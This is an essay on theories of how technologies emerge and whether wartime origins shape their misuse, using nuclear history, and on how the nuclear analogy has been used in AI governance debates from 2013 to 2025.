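The American political theorist Langdon Winner argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) that the design of a machine can settle who has power over whom. He thought that people could have designed or arranged many technologies differently and got different results.

One of Winner's examples is a tomato harvester that researchers developed at the University of California. Each machine cost more than $50,000, so it suited only large farms. The number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s an estimated 32,000 jobs had gone. The universities had favoured large farms for decades, and their researchers built a machine that large farms could use. Winner knew of nobody who thought this was a plot. He wrote that people have by far the most choice about a flexible technology when they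 first introduce it. After that, equipment, investment and habit make the early choices very hard to undo.

This supports premise 1, and the submarine reactor that became a power station fits it well. But Winner thought other technologies are intractable, meaning that no change of design would alter their political effects. His clearest example was the atomic bomb. He argued that any country that has one needs a strict chain of command to control it, whatever its system of government.

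The example poses a problem for the argument from conditions. If the bomb's destructive power makes a chain of command necessary, a bomb developed slowly in peacetime would need one too. Governments have also had more choice than Winner allowed. The hierarchy was strict throughout, but presidents could decide how much authority to delegate. After Nagasaki, Truman ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his approval, but in the late 1950s Eisenhower authorized some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in an emergency.

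Winner worried about nuclear power for similar reasons. He thought that if reactors ran on recycled plutonium, governments might use wiretaps, informers and even martial law to protect it from thieves. France has used recycled plutonium in its power stations since the 1980s. It guards the shipments heavily and keeps details of them secret, but it is still a democracy with ordinary courts, so the political effects Winner feared are at least avoidable.

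### Knowing too little, then acting too late

David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, published *The Social Control of Technology* in the same year as Winner's essay. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes his summary of what he called the dilemma of control: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people can see the harm, so much of the economy depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes much of the difficulty of changing it to groups that have formed around the technology and want it to continue.

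On this view, the conditions in which a technology emerges matter because they determine who makes decisions about it while it is still easy to change. In wartime, the people deciding are mostly soldiers and officials working in secret.

Collingridge's account fits the spring of 1939, when Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at ten per cent. It also fits Asilomar, where biologists agreed on strict rules for dangers that turned out to be smaller than they had feared. It does not fit 1944 to 1946. Niels Bohr had warned of an arms race, and Roosevelt and Churchill knew enough to act, but they refused because they wanted to keep the advantage.

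*Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* denies that Collingridge found a true dilemma. One reason to agree is that people may, for a time, know enough about a technology and still be able to change course. For nuclear weapons, the best candidate for such a period is the two and a half years or so from Bohr's first appeal to the failure of the Baruch Plan. During the first half of that period, wartime secrecy kept most of the people who might have objected from doing so.

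Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that people can correct later. Genus and Stirling revisit his work in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, in light of newer concerns about responsible innovation. Correctability is a useful standard for judging nuclear power. A large reactor that takes ten years to build may look like the cheapest option, but its owners may discover a mistake only after they have spent the money.

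### Momentum and context

The American historian Thomas Hughes called what makes an established technology hard to redirect "momentum". In *Networks of Power* (1983) he compared electricity supply in Chicago, Berlin and London, treating each as a system whose generators, cables, companies, laws and customers had to fit together. Kranzberg (1986) recounts in *Technology and History* that a private company in Chicago pursued the most efficient technology, while the city governments in Berlin and London cared more about their own authority and fell behind. Hughes argued that society influences a system most when it is young. As the system grows, more people and money depend on it, and it influences society more.

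Hughes had developed the idea in a 1969 essay about the German chemists who made ammonia from the nitrogen in air. After the First World War, BASF had costly high-pressure plants and a large staff who knew how to run them. The company used this knowledge to make methanol and then petrol from coal. The petrol was too expensive to compete with imported oil. In December 1933 IG Farben, the group that BASF had joined, signed an agreement under which Hitler's government guaranteed a price for the petrol. Hughes argued that the company's commitment to its process helped bring about this alliance.

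Wartime expansion mattered here only through fifteen years of commercial decisions, some of which the company could have made differently. Hughes's case also complicates the idea that a technology arrives in good or bad conditions, because the company's investment in the technology gave it a reason to support a bad government.

Melvin Kranzberg, who helped found the history of technology as an academic field in the United States, put more weight on the setting in which people use a technology. His First Law is that technology "is neither good nor bad; nor is it neutral". He meant that technology has effects far beyond its purpose, and that the same technology can have very different results in different places.

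Kranzberg's main example is the insecticide DDT. Western countries banned it because it harmed wildlife and they could afford substitutes. India kept using it, and according to World Health Organization figures that Kranzberg cited, malaria there fell from 100 million cases a year to 15,000, and deaths from 750,000 a year to 1,500. DDT had the same origins in both places, so its origins cannot explain why governments treated it differently.

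In *Kranzberg's First and Second Laws* (Schatzberg and Vinsel, 2018), Eric Schatzberg complains that Kranzberg never made the First Law very clear. The law is also compatible with almost any outcome, so it is more of a warning than a finding. Kranzberg acknowledged that historians did not know whether technology is the main force that shapes society, and that they might never agree. But he gave good evidence that momentum has limits, pointing out that Americans had spent billions of dollars on nuclear power plants and then abandoned them unfinished.

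### Who keeps a technology going

According to the American Physical Society's *Reviews* (1994), it had been widely accepted that technological imperatives drove much of the nuclear arms race. MacKenzie's *Inventing Accuracy* (1990) tested this idea on missile guidance. American missiles became far more accurate between the 1950s and the 1980s, and it was easy to assume that this was simply the result of engineers continuing to work on the problem.

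Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, found that organisations wanted different things from guidance technology. The US Air Force wanted great accuracy so that it could destroy Soviet missiles in their silos. The Navy at first planned to deter an attack by threatening cities, which required much less accuracy. Airlines used related instruments, and once these were accurate enough for an ocean crossing, they cared more about reliability and cost. So the accuracy of missiles depended on what their buyers meant to do with them, and those plans changed after the weapons had been built.

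In the essay collection *Knowing Machines* (1996), MacKenzie argued against economists who wrote of "natural trajectories" of technology. He agreed that technical change often follows a steady path and has momentum, but "never momentum of its own". He cited Hughes's study of the German chemists because it showed who had supplied the momentum.

MacKenzie argues that trends continue partly because people expect them to and act on that expectation. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, the computer industry expected the fastest machines to become ten times faster about every five years, so the designer of the ETA10 supercomputer decided it had to be ten times as fast as its predecessor. An expert told him to expect chips about four times as fast, so he got the remaining factor of 2.5 by using several processors at once. The forecast came true partly because he had designed to it. It also discouraged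 designers from aiming higher, which would have cost more and carried more risk.

Fear of a rival can work in the same way. Truman approved the hydrogen bomb after hearing that the Russians could build one. If governments come to believe that conflict and dangerous technologies tend to produce each other, they may fund such technologies early because they expect rivals to do so. The tendency would then be real, but partly because people believed in it.

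In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi questioned whether the invention of the bomb is permanent. Tacit knowledge is skill that people cannot fully write down, such as how to ride a bicycle. If designing a bomb takes such skill, and the designers retire without training anyone, a country that wanted the bomb again would have to reinvent much of it.

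Their newspaper article of the same year, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, sets out the evidence. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy, but the laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the Nagasaki bomb. Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to make the original. Britain also took longer, although some of its scientists had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos. By the 1990s the United States had only a few dozen fully experienced designers.

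The Soviet comparison is weaker than it looks, because much of the delay came from producing plutonium in a country devastated by the war. The two sociologists acknowledged this, and also acknowledged that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude weapon fairly quickly. But their argument depends only on nuclear weapons needing constant work from trained people, which seems right, and not on the skill disappearing completely. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) similarly describes a weapons complex as a network of materials, skills, meanings and institutions, and argues that a country makes disarmament harder to reverse by taking the whole network apart.

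In *The Shock of the Old* (2006), the British historian David Edgerton objected to histories that concentrate on inventions and the years just after them. He wanted historians to ask which technologies people used, how much, and what they could have used instead. During the Second World War, for example, the German army spent heavily on the V-2 rocket while relying on more than a million horses.

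Edgerton's approach weakens premise 1 by making first use a small part of a technology's history. Most flights have taken place long after 1918, and most ammonia has gone into fertiliser. Nuclear weapons have a much longer history of deterrence, testing and accidents than of attacks on cities. The approach is less reassuring for a technology that could cause a disaster early on that nobody could recover from, because decades of good use would not make up for it.

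### Where they disagree

Winner and MacKenzie disagree most directly about the bomb. Winner treats its requirements as fixed, while MacKenzie treats nearly everything about it as the result of choices people could have made differently. Both can be partly right, because a country with nuclear weapons needs a reliable chain of command but does not have to keep the weapons. South Africa built six and dismantled them around 1990.

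The larger disagreement is about when the important decisions are made. Winner and Collingridge place them near the start, so they would study the Manhattan Project. Hughes allows for change while a system is young. Kranzberg and Edgerton expect people in other places and later decades to find new uses for a technology, so on their view the eighty years since 1945 are at least as informative as the six years before.

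None of these writers holds that a technology's origins alone determine how it is used. Their examples suggest that origins matter most when a technology is expensive, slow to build and hard to alter, like a power reactor, and much less when people can cheaply adapt it to other uses, like a computer. Weapons are a special case because their makers design them to do harm. Even so, Truman's order and the restraint in Korea show that governments can change the rules for using them.

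### Three ways war and technology could be connected

If premise 4 is true and there is a tendency, there are at least three possible reasons for it, and each would call for a different response.

War may speed up the development of technologies that scientists already think possible. The American bomb and penicillin are the best examples. War has this effect only when the underlying discovery has already been made and the country has industry to spare, which is why the Second World War slowed the German and Soviet bomb programmes. If so, peace would delay such technologies but not prevent them.

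Alternatively, the technology may create the rivalry. Stalin ordered a crash programme within weeks of Hiroshima, and the United States responded to his first test by developing the hydrogen bomb. If rivalries mainly start this way, an agreement about the technology could remove the cause of the conflict, as Bohr hoped. But it is hard to find two countries that were on good terms until one of them developed a new weapon. The Soviet Union and the United States were already quarrelling about Poland before Hiroshima. China and India fought a border war in 1962, two years before the first Chinese nuclear test. Pakistan started its weapons programme in January 1972, a few weeks after losing a war to India and two years before India's first test.

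That order of events fits a third explanation, in which competition between states produces both the wars and the weapons. The German government was already rearming when it required companies to report discoveries like tabun, years before it was at war. If rivalry is the underlying cause, better relations should do more than a treaty about one weapon, which leaves the rivalry in place. The case of Argentina and Brazil supports this. Each had a nuclear programme that worried the other, but relations improved in the 1980s, and in 1991 they agreed to inspect each other's sites.

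These explanations can all be true at once, and they probably were for the United States and the Soviet Union. Their rivalry came before the bomb, wartime spending funded the bomb, and the bomb made the rivalry worse. None of the explanations accounts well for the Soviet biological programme, because it expanded while relations with the United States were improving.

### What studies of military research found

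Most of the systematic evidence concerns the effect of military money on technology. In *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (2006), Vernon Ruttan, an economist at the University of Minnesota, argued that military buying had been an important source of new technology across much of American industry. He studied aircraft, nuclear power, computers, semiconductors, the internet, and satellites for communication and observing the earth, and concluded that each would have developed substantially later without military support.

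He studied the history of each industry and judged what would have happened without military involvement. His judgement is plausible for nuclear power, because no private company could afford the early work. But the armed forces were heavily involved in all six industries he studied, so his sample cannot be used to estimate how common such involvement is. Electric power and the motor car had both spread widely in the United States before 1917 without much military help.

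Half of the industries Ruttan studied developed mainly after 1945. The Pentagon paid for the first version of the internet in 1969, and missiles and spacecraft provided an early market for microchips. These cases are better evidence for the effect of long rivalry than of war. They also concern how quickly technologies develop rather than whether they are misused, since most people use microchips and the internet for civilian purposes. Ruttan thought that, without a major war, military buying was unlikely to be an important source of revolutionary technologies again, because the defence industries and the wider economy had changed.

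A better design compares places that received wartime money with places that did not. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, did this for the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the agency through which Vannevar Bush ran American war research. The agency transferred the atomic bomb project to the Army partway through the war. It placed more than 2,200 contracts, worth about half a billion dollars, for radar, rockets, medicine and other work. Gross and Sampat collected data on every invention the agency funded, then compared local clusters, each a field of technology in one county, by the share of their wartime invention that it had paid for.

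The clusters with more wartime funding gained more high-technology companies and jobs after the war, and the effects lasted until at least the 1970s. Gross and Sampat attribute this mainly to agglomeration, in which companies and skilled people move to where others like them already work. *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs* (2020), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of an earlier version of their paper, adds that a large government programme of this kind can also change the direction of technological progress.

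This is good evidence that conditions of emergence have lasting effects. It also counts against the idea that war only brings forward inventions that were coming anyway. If that were true, a lull should have followed, but these clusters kept growing. But officials may have given contracts to places that would have grown fastest in any case, although comparing the clusters before the war helps to check for that. Some of the growth may also have come at the expense of other counties, so the national gain could have been smaller than the gap between clusters.

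The study cannot say whether war research leads to harmful use. The agency that paid for rockets also helped to organise penicillin.

### How much one wartime arrival proves

Bayes's rule shows how far a single case should change anyone's mind about which of two hypotheses is true. The measure is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true.

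Since the world wars filled about ten years of the twentieth century, the chance reading gives a technology that arrives at a random date a probability of about 0.1 of arriving during one of them. Suppose that on the tendency reading, war draws technologies forward strongly enough to make the probability 0.5. This figure is invented, but it is useful for seeing how the calculation works. If nuclear technology arrived in wartime, the ratio is

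0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5

so the case favours the tendency reading by 5 to 1. Someone who had thought the two readings equally likely should now give the tendency reading a probability of 5/6, or about 83 per cent. Someone who had started at 20 per cent should move to about 56 per cent.

The result depends on the invented figure. A milder tendency, with a probability of 0.2, would give a ratio of only 2 to 1. The result also depends on whether "arrival" means one date or a period. If it means the whole period from the discovery of fission to its use, the chance of overlapping a world war by accident was about one in four, so the ratio could be at most about 4 to 1, even if a tendency made an overlap certain.

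### The effect of choosing a striking case

The calculation assumes that someone picked a technology without knowing when it arrived, but people discuss fission because it arrived during a world war and was used to destroy two cities. If it had developed quietly in peacetime, they would have chosen another example.

If a writer looks through *n* transformative technologies and writes about one that arrived in wartime, if there is one, the example is evidence only that at least one of them did. The probability of this is 1 − 0.9ⁿ on the chance reading, where each technology has a 10% chance of arriving in wartime, and 1 − 0.5ⁿ on the tendency reading, where each has a 50% chance.

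| Technologies the writer looked through | Probability of finding a wartime case, chance reading | Probability, tendency reading | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% | 5.0 |
| 2 | 19% | 75% | 3.9 |
| 5 | 41% | 97% | 2.4 |
| 10 | 65% | 99.9% | 1.5 |
| 20 | 88% | almost 100% | 1.1 |

A writer with ten technologies to choose from will probably find a wartime example even if war has no influence. The case of fission should therefore raise someone's confidence that war has an influence from 50 per cent to only about 61 per cent.

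Selection also affects which inventions people call transformative. War can make an ordinary technology important, as it did with chlorine, so any list that includes poison gas will contain at least one wartime arrival, whichever reading is true. People also leave out failures when they count what a war produced, such as the aircraft carrier made of ice and wood pulp that the British spent time and money planning during the Second World War.

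### Which date to count

If we date fission from its discovery, it arrived in peacetime. The probability of a peacetime arrival is 0.9 on the chance reading and 0.5 on the tendency reading, so with this date the evidence from fission favours the chance reading by 1.8 to 1.

If the arrivals are independent, we can add the six other technologies by multiplying their ratios. Each arrival during a world war multiplies the odds in favour of a tendency by 5, and each arrival outside one multiplies them by 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56. Reclassifying one technology therefore changes the odds by a factor of nine.

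The computer is the easiest technology to reclassify. It counts as a wartime invention if Colossus or ENIAC came first, and arguably as a peacetime one if John Atanasoff's machine did.

| Date counted | In a world war | Outside one | Odds, tendency to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 1 | 6 | 1 to 7 |
| Discovery, if Atanasoff was first | 0 | 7 | 1 to 61 |
| Development | 4 | 3 | 107 to 1 |
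| Development, if Atanasoff was first | 3 | 4 | 12 to 1 |
| First large use | 5 | 2 | 965 to 1 |

The direction of these results is more informative than their size. Scientists make discoveries in both peace and war, while governments at war pay to develop and use those that look helpful, as happened with fission.

The large numbers are not believable. Deliberately including technologies from both war and peace largely fixes the counts in advance. The bomb, penicillin and the computer also all came out of the same war, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence. Counting them as one reduces the odds for development from 107:1 to about 4:1.

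Which wars are counted also matters. Including the Iran-Iraq War, because nerve agents were used in it, would make first use look even more like a wartime event. But if all regional wars count, the probability that a technology would arrive in wartime by chance rises from 0.1 to nearly 1, and a wartime arrival is no longer evidence of a tendency.

The discussion so far concerns whether technologies arrive in war, but the argument about misuse requires dangerous technologies to do so more often than harmless ones. By date of development, two of the three weapons (the bomb and gas, but not nerve agents) arrived in a world war, as did two of the four other technologies (penicillin and the computer), which is hardly a difference. Germany built its nerve agent factories during the war, so one could reasonably count nerve agents as a wartime arrival too, in which case all three weapons arrived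 in wartime, compared with half of the rest. But if five of the seven technologies arrived in wartime, and weapons were no more likely to do so than the others, all three weapons would still be among the five about 29 per cent of the time.

A fairer test would need a list of transformative technologies drawn up by someone who had not looked at the dates, and a rule for dating them. With ten technologies and the same invented probabilities, three wartime arrivals would favour a tendency by about 2 to 1, while two would favour chance by more than 4 to 1. A dispute over who invented the computer could still reverse the result, because it could change whether the computer counts as a wartime arrival.

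## 2013 to 2025: how the comparison entered the debate about AI

Most people who compared AI with the bomb in these years started from the bomb rather than from a list of technologies, and most of them were not asking whether it arrived at a bad time. Early writers asked whether political leaders can deal with a dangerous invention at all, and whether a scientist who sees the danger coming can do much about it. Later writers mostly asked which nuclear treaties and agencies could serve as models for governing AI.

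### A test that leaders had already failed

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small Californian group that studied risks from advanced AI. That year he asked on the web forum LessWrong whether the world's elites would handle AI well without special help. He set out a hopeful case that they would, but did not endorse it. A year later another forum member answered with a parable.

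One writer tells the early history of nuclear weapons as a story with the names left out, revealing only at the end that the technology is nuclear fission, the country that develops it is the United States and the scientist is John von Neumann. In the story, a large Western country finishes a government project that could improve every part of its economy. It hurriedly tries a prototype on a poor foreign country, and hundreds of thousands of people die. A rival in the East is bound to copy the technology, though experts expect this to take a decade or more. A famous scientist proposes an ultimatum that the rival accept inspectors or be destroyed. The politicians do nothing useful, the rival needs only half the expected time, and an arms race begins.

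The writer argued in the comments that leaders who had mishandled nuclear weapons would also mishandle AI, because AI would be a harder problem. The danger of nuclear weapons was about as clear as a danger can be, since the physics was settled, respected scientists had given warnings, and two cities had been destroyed. AI would be harder to understand, its power would be harder to predict, and a clear warning would be less likely to come in time. People would also be less willing to give AI up because it would be more useful to civilians.

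Several readers objected to the scientist's plan. They argued that to enforce it, the United States would have needed inspectors in the research institutes of every possible rival, and would have had to destroy every rival that refused. Stalin would never have agreed, they said, so the ultimatum would have meant war, and the Americans had too few bombs to be sure of winning. One reader added that von Neumann had really wanted a surprise attack, and that the ultimatum was closer to Bertrand Russell's idea.

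If the plan was bad, leaders did not fail by rejecting it. The writer had partly allowed for this by calling any plan for more war a last resort in the parable and complaining that nobody found a better one. That complaint is fair for 1946 but weaker for later decades, when governments slowed the spread of nuclear weapons and cut their stockpiles, as other readers pointed out.

Another reader doubted that AI would start an arms race. He thought it would be no more useful to armies than any other technology, that it would arrive too quickly for a race, and that politicians would not be involved at all. The last prediction now looks wrong. Röhrlich's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* mentions Sam Altman's testimony to the US Senate in May 2023 and the European Union's AI law, which entered into force in August 2024.

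The argument that leaders failed an easier test with nuclear weapons works only if that test was easier in every way that matters. The danger was clearer, but the conditions were arguably worse. One reader thought the Cold War made nuclear peace harder to keep than it would have been in most periods. In 1946 Truman was dealing with Stalin, relying on Leslie Groves's secret and mistaken estimates, and governing a country tired of war. A less obvious danger in a calmer period might be easier to manage.

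According to the writer, nuclear control failed because restraint offered politicians no profits, taxes or votes. If that is the right explanation, control would have failed in peacetime too, and the war hardly mattered. The parable and the argument from conditions are both pessimistic about AI, but they explain the failure of nuclear control differently.

### Szilard as a test case

MIRI also wanted to know whether early warnings do any good. Some people had argued that work on AI safety had features that successful efforts to prevent a disaster rarely share. *Examples of early action on risks* (AI Impacts, 2016) lists these features: the problem is new, eminent scientists are not worried, the prediction is complicated, the remedy is of little use for anything else, nobody finds out along the way whether it is working, and the work starts at least fifteen years ahead. The rarity of such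 successes would be a reason for pessimism about AI if people had often made such efforts and failed, but not if hardly anyone had tried.

Katja Grace chose Leo Szilard because he fitted most of this description. Other scientists took little interest in his worry for at least five years. The bomb arrived eleven years after his patent, less than the fifteen in the description, but he may well have expected it to take longer. AI Impacts, the research group that Grace led, judged him a reasonably good example. It also considered H. G. Wells, whose novel about atomic bombs came out 31 years before Hiroshima, but people write novels for many reasons other than to prevent the events they describe.

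MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises Grace's findings and warns that nobody had independently checked the conclusions. Szilard's predictions were good, but his patent neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military. His campaign for secrecy probably slowed the German project somewhat, but Germany fell so far behind for other reasons that this may not have mattered. The letter to Roosevelt led to the Uranium Committee, which does not seem to have caused the later acceleration of the American project.

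One conclusion, that Frédéric Joliot-Curie's paper on neutrons caused several powers to start weapons programmes, is too strong. The paper alarmed officials in Germany and Britain, but Britain's serious effort began with Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls's calculation.

Szilard's record is also evidence about the effect of conditions, though Grace was not looking for that. Being right early seems to have helped him less than wanting what the government was about to want anyway. He was most successful when his aims suited a country preparing for war, as with the letter of 1939 and the secrecy of 1940. He failed when he sought secrecy in 1935, when war seemed distant, and when he asked a country at war to hold back a finished weapon in July 1945.

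Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis later wrote a study of how the atomic scientists failed to influence decisions. Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, accepts a weak version of its thesis, that people who want influence need a good understanding of the institutions they work with. He is not fully convinced by the strong version, that only decision-makers can reliably affect decisions. The review of fission papers in 1940 counts a little against the strong version, because physicists set it up without the government.

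AI safety no longer has one of the features on the list, a lack of concern among eminent scientists. In May 2023 hundreds of leading figures in AI signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *Today's AI Threat*, published by CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, called the statement's nuclear comparison misleadingly simple and warned that equating the two threats could bring back the all-or-nothing thinking that had made the nuclear arms race so dangerous.

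### Ord's reference case

Ord studied the bomb because people knew from the start how important it would be, historians have examined it closely, and five countries tried to build one at the same time, so their mistakes can be compared. He did not expect AI to follow the same course, but he thought the bomb project was similar enough to offer useful warnings.

His most specific lesson for AI comes from spying. Ord wrote that ideas had leaked from the American and British programmes between about two months and two years after each breakthrough. The MAUD Committee, for example, reported in July 1941, and a summary reached the Soviet Union that September. He was answering some people who had suggested that developers should first make AI more powerful and then work out how to control it just before it reached general intelligence. A laboratory that followed this plan would have rivals just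 behind it when it stopped to work on safety.

Ord guesses that spying will still work well, though he takes seriously the objection that the Soviet Union had unusual advantages. Many educated people in the West believed in communism and spied without pay. By one estimate, about 150 people belonged to communist cells at Cambridge alone. Ord guesses that a belief in open technology could motivate people in a similar way. If he is right, developers of AI will usually have a real rival close behind them. That would make their position different from that of the Americans in 1944. *Are you really in a race?* treats the American race with Germany as a mistake.

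Ord published this in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. His reasons for hope were that no total war was in prospect, the technologies were not weapons, and companies rather than national programmes were developing them. Some of these reasons have held up better than others.

The absence of total war is important because the United States bombed Hiroshima during one. Ord hoped that this absence would also prevent an arms race, but Truman approved the hydrogen bomb programme in peacetime, which is a reason to doubt that. The claim that AI is not a weapon is still true of most AI, though by the summer of 2026 the technology news site The Information was describing alarm over cyberattacks by AI agents. Ord's expectation about companies was correct. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) reports that companies built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023 and governments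 built two.

### Rhodes and his readers

Richard Rhodes published *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* in 1986, and it became popular among AI researchers more than thirty years later. Marketplace's *What our nuclear history can teach us about AI* (2023), an interview with the journalist Dylan Matthews, came out the week after the film *Oppenheimer* opened. By then, histories of the Manhattan Project were required reading for some researchers, and leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic were describing the risks of AI in nuclear terms. *Notes on Dark Sun* connects the popularity of Rhodes's book with *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, which predicted a new Manhattan Project for AI.

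The Information calls Rhodes's book essential reading at Anthropic. The company's head, Dario Amodei, counts it among his favourites and has said he identifies with Szilard. He has put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" for civilisation at 25 per cent. In late 2025 Anthropic's book club ordered 100 copies and invited Rhodes to speak.

Rhodes disagreed with his readers. He told them he had déjà vu, because people had expected nearly every new technology to destroy the world. When the English began burning coal in the seventeenth century, preachers called it the devil's excrement. In his view, societies slowly tame a technology with legal, moral and cultural controls.

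Coal is a strange example to find reassuring. Its smoke killed thousands of Londoners in December 1952, and Parliament passed the Clean Air Act in 1956, some three centuries after the sermons. Controls on nuclear weapons also came after two cities were destroyed. Rhodes may be right about how societies usually behave, but slow control helps only when the early harm is small enough to recover from.

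*Notes on Dark Sun* suggests that AI researchers are reading the wrong book. *Dark Sun* is Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, in which the Americans already have a powerful technology and are making it much bigger. They are racing a communist rival, secrets are leaking and computing power is short. These conditions are closer to those of AI in 2024 than conditions at Los Alamos in 1943 were. The choice of book matters to the argument that transformative technologies arrive in conditions that lead to misuse, because the Manhattan Project ended with the destruction of two cities, while the hydrogen bomb led to an arms race but has not so far been used in war.

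### Barak on cost and delay

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, read Rhodes's first book on holiday in 2023 and wrote *Reflections on Making the Atomic Bomb* about it. He was struck by how much of the bomb's cost came from haste. After the war, many countries could have built one for far less. Barak suggests as a general rule that the cost of a new advance falls exponentially, so that the advance goes from impossible to inevitable.

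This gives a simple way to estimate how much a war speeds things up. Suppose the cost of a project halves every *h* years, and a government starts when the cost falls to what it is willing to pay. If a war makes it willing to pay *f* times as much, the project starts earlier by

*h* × log₂ *f* years

If the cost halves every two years and a government is willing to pay 32 times as much, that is five halvings, or 10 years. For the same reason, Barak is doubtful about pausing AI. When the pause ends, the cost will have fallen for everyone, so several companies or countries may reach the same point at about the same time.

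The rule assumes that the cost falls by itself, and the bomb is poor evidence for that. Later programmes were cheaper partly because the Americans had gone first. Hiroshima proved that the weapon worked, and on 12 August 1945 the US government published the Smyth Report, which outlined how to separate uranium, build reactors and make plutonium. In AI, much of the fall in cost comes from the research that a pause might stop, so a pause that most developers joined would lengthen *h* and cause a longer delay than Barak expects.

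Barak also saw two large differences. First, physicists could estimate the size of a bomb with pen and paper before anyone had enough uranium to test it, whereas nobody can calculate what an AI system will be able to do in several years. Governments may therefore race towards something nobody can describe, and it will be hard to show them they are mistaken. Second, a more powerful bomb is more dangerous, but a more capable AI can be safer, as with self-driving cars. In computer security and biology, AI can help both attackers and defenders, and Barak did not claim to know which would gain more.

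He concluded that the technology may be inevitable but the way people use it is not. Nothing had guaranteed that the world would keep thousands of hydrogen bombs ready to launch, or that only nine countries would have nuclear weapons.

### Hatz's review

By 2025 the academic literature was large enough to review. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, searched two scholarly databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language work that used nuclear history to discuss AI governance, and followed up the references. She excluded works that barely engaged with a nuclear case, made no recommendation about AI, or only proposed extending existing treaties to particular uses of AI. She sorted the remaining 43 works into four problem areas.

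| Problem area | Nuclear history used | One lesson drawn for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early development and control | Szilard, the Manhattan Project, the Baruch Plan | Radical proposals get a serious hearing only briefly |
| International security | Arms races and deterrence | Closely matched rivals are especially dangerous |
| International institutions | The International Atomic Energy Agency, arms control treaties | Chips may be easier to monitor than software |
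| Safety rules within a country | Regulation of power stations, liability law | Developers should show in advance that risks are below a set limit |

Nearly all the work on conditions of emergence is in the first area, which includes Grace, Ord, and Zaidi and Dafoe's work on international control. Hatz found that interest later moved from the 1940s to treaties and regulators. She suspects that AI changes so fast that a different part of nuclear history may become the most relevant before researchers finish studying the current one.

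Hatz answers the common objection that AI and nuclear technology are too different to compare by arguing that most of the uses she found don't require a close similarity. People can adapt concepts from nuclear strategy. For example, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues turned mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which the threat of sabotage to their AI projects deters rivals from seeking dominance. People can also draw warnings from nuclear history, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan. And because governments once seriously discussed international ownership of uranium, it is easier to propose something equally bold for AI chips.

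This is a good defence of reading nuclear history. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) records that policy experts were still meeting to discuss the lessons of that history in February 2026. But the defence does not help the argument from conditions, which is a forecast. A warning is useful if AI could go wrong in the same way, but a forecast needs the same causes to be at work with roughly the same strength, so the differences between AI and nuclear weapons matter a great deal.

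Her selection rules also favour her conclusion. A scholar who decided that nuclear history holds no lessons for AI would have had no recommendation to make, so would probably not have been among the 43.

### A technology with many uses

In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in September 2024, Kevin Klyman and Raphael Piliero argued mainly against copying nuclear treaties for AI. They preferred rules about behaviour, such as the Cold War agreement that kept American and Soviet ships from manoeuvring dangerously near each other. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn also argued mainly against copying nuclear treaties, in AI Frontiers in June 2025, but preferred standards bodies like the one for civil aviation. Both pairs could be right and AI could still be arriving at a bad time. Klyman and Piliero concede much of premise 5 themselves when they list, as a similarity, that both technologies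 emerged during competition between great powers.

Their objections therefore have to be tested again against a different argument. The best-known objection is that AI is a general-purpose technology. Horowitz and Kahn point out that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy and that the most important political use of nuclear technology is the bomb, while most uses of AI will be commercial.

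This makes good use much more likely, as it did with the computer. Even if AI emerged during a war, hospitals and programmers would want it, as civilians wanted penicillin.

General use also gives more people the means to do harm. Klyman and Piliero note that a system that helps chemists design drugs could help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. The nerve agent tabun similarly came from a search for insecticides, but producing it in quantity required the resources of the German state.

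Even without a war or an arms race, the number of users can matter more than how well each of them behaves. Suppose nine governments have a weapon, and each has a 1 per cent chance of using it in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 9 per cent. If 1,000 groups can misuse a widely available AI system, and each is a tenth as likely to do so, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. These numbers are invented, and one misuse of AI might do far less damage than a nuclear attack.

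The general-purpose objection weakens premise 1, because the conditions in which AI arrives should affect its use less than they did for fission, but this is only partly good news. In 2025 Horowitz and Kahn thought it was still uncertain whether AI would help unskilled people make weapons of mass destruction, and compared the risk to that of training more physicists. This comparison understates the risk, because a physicist takes years to train, while anyone with the hardware can copy a model in hours.

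Klyman and Piliero also argue that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and military use, which AI lacks. They are wrong that reprocessing spent fuel has no peaceful purpose, because France does it to recycle plutonium for its power stations. Röhrlich, a historian of the International Atomic Energy Agency, says that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were arguments about where the line was. Governments negotiated it over many years and might do the same for AI, though it would probably be harder.

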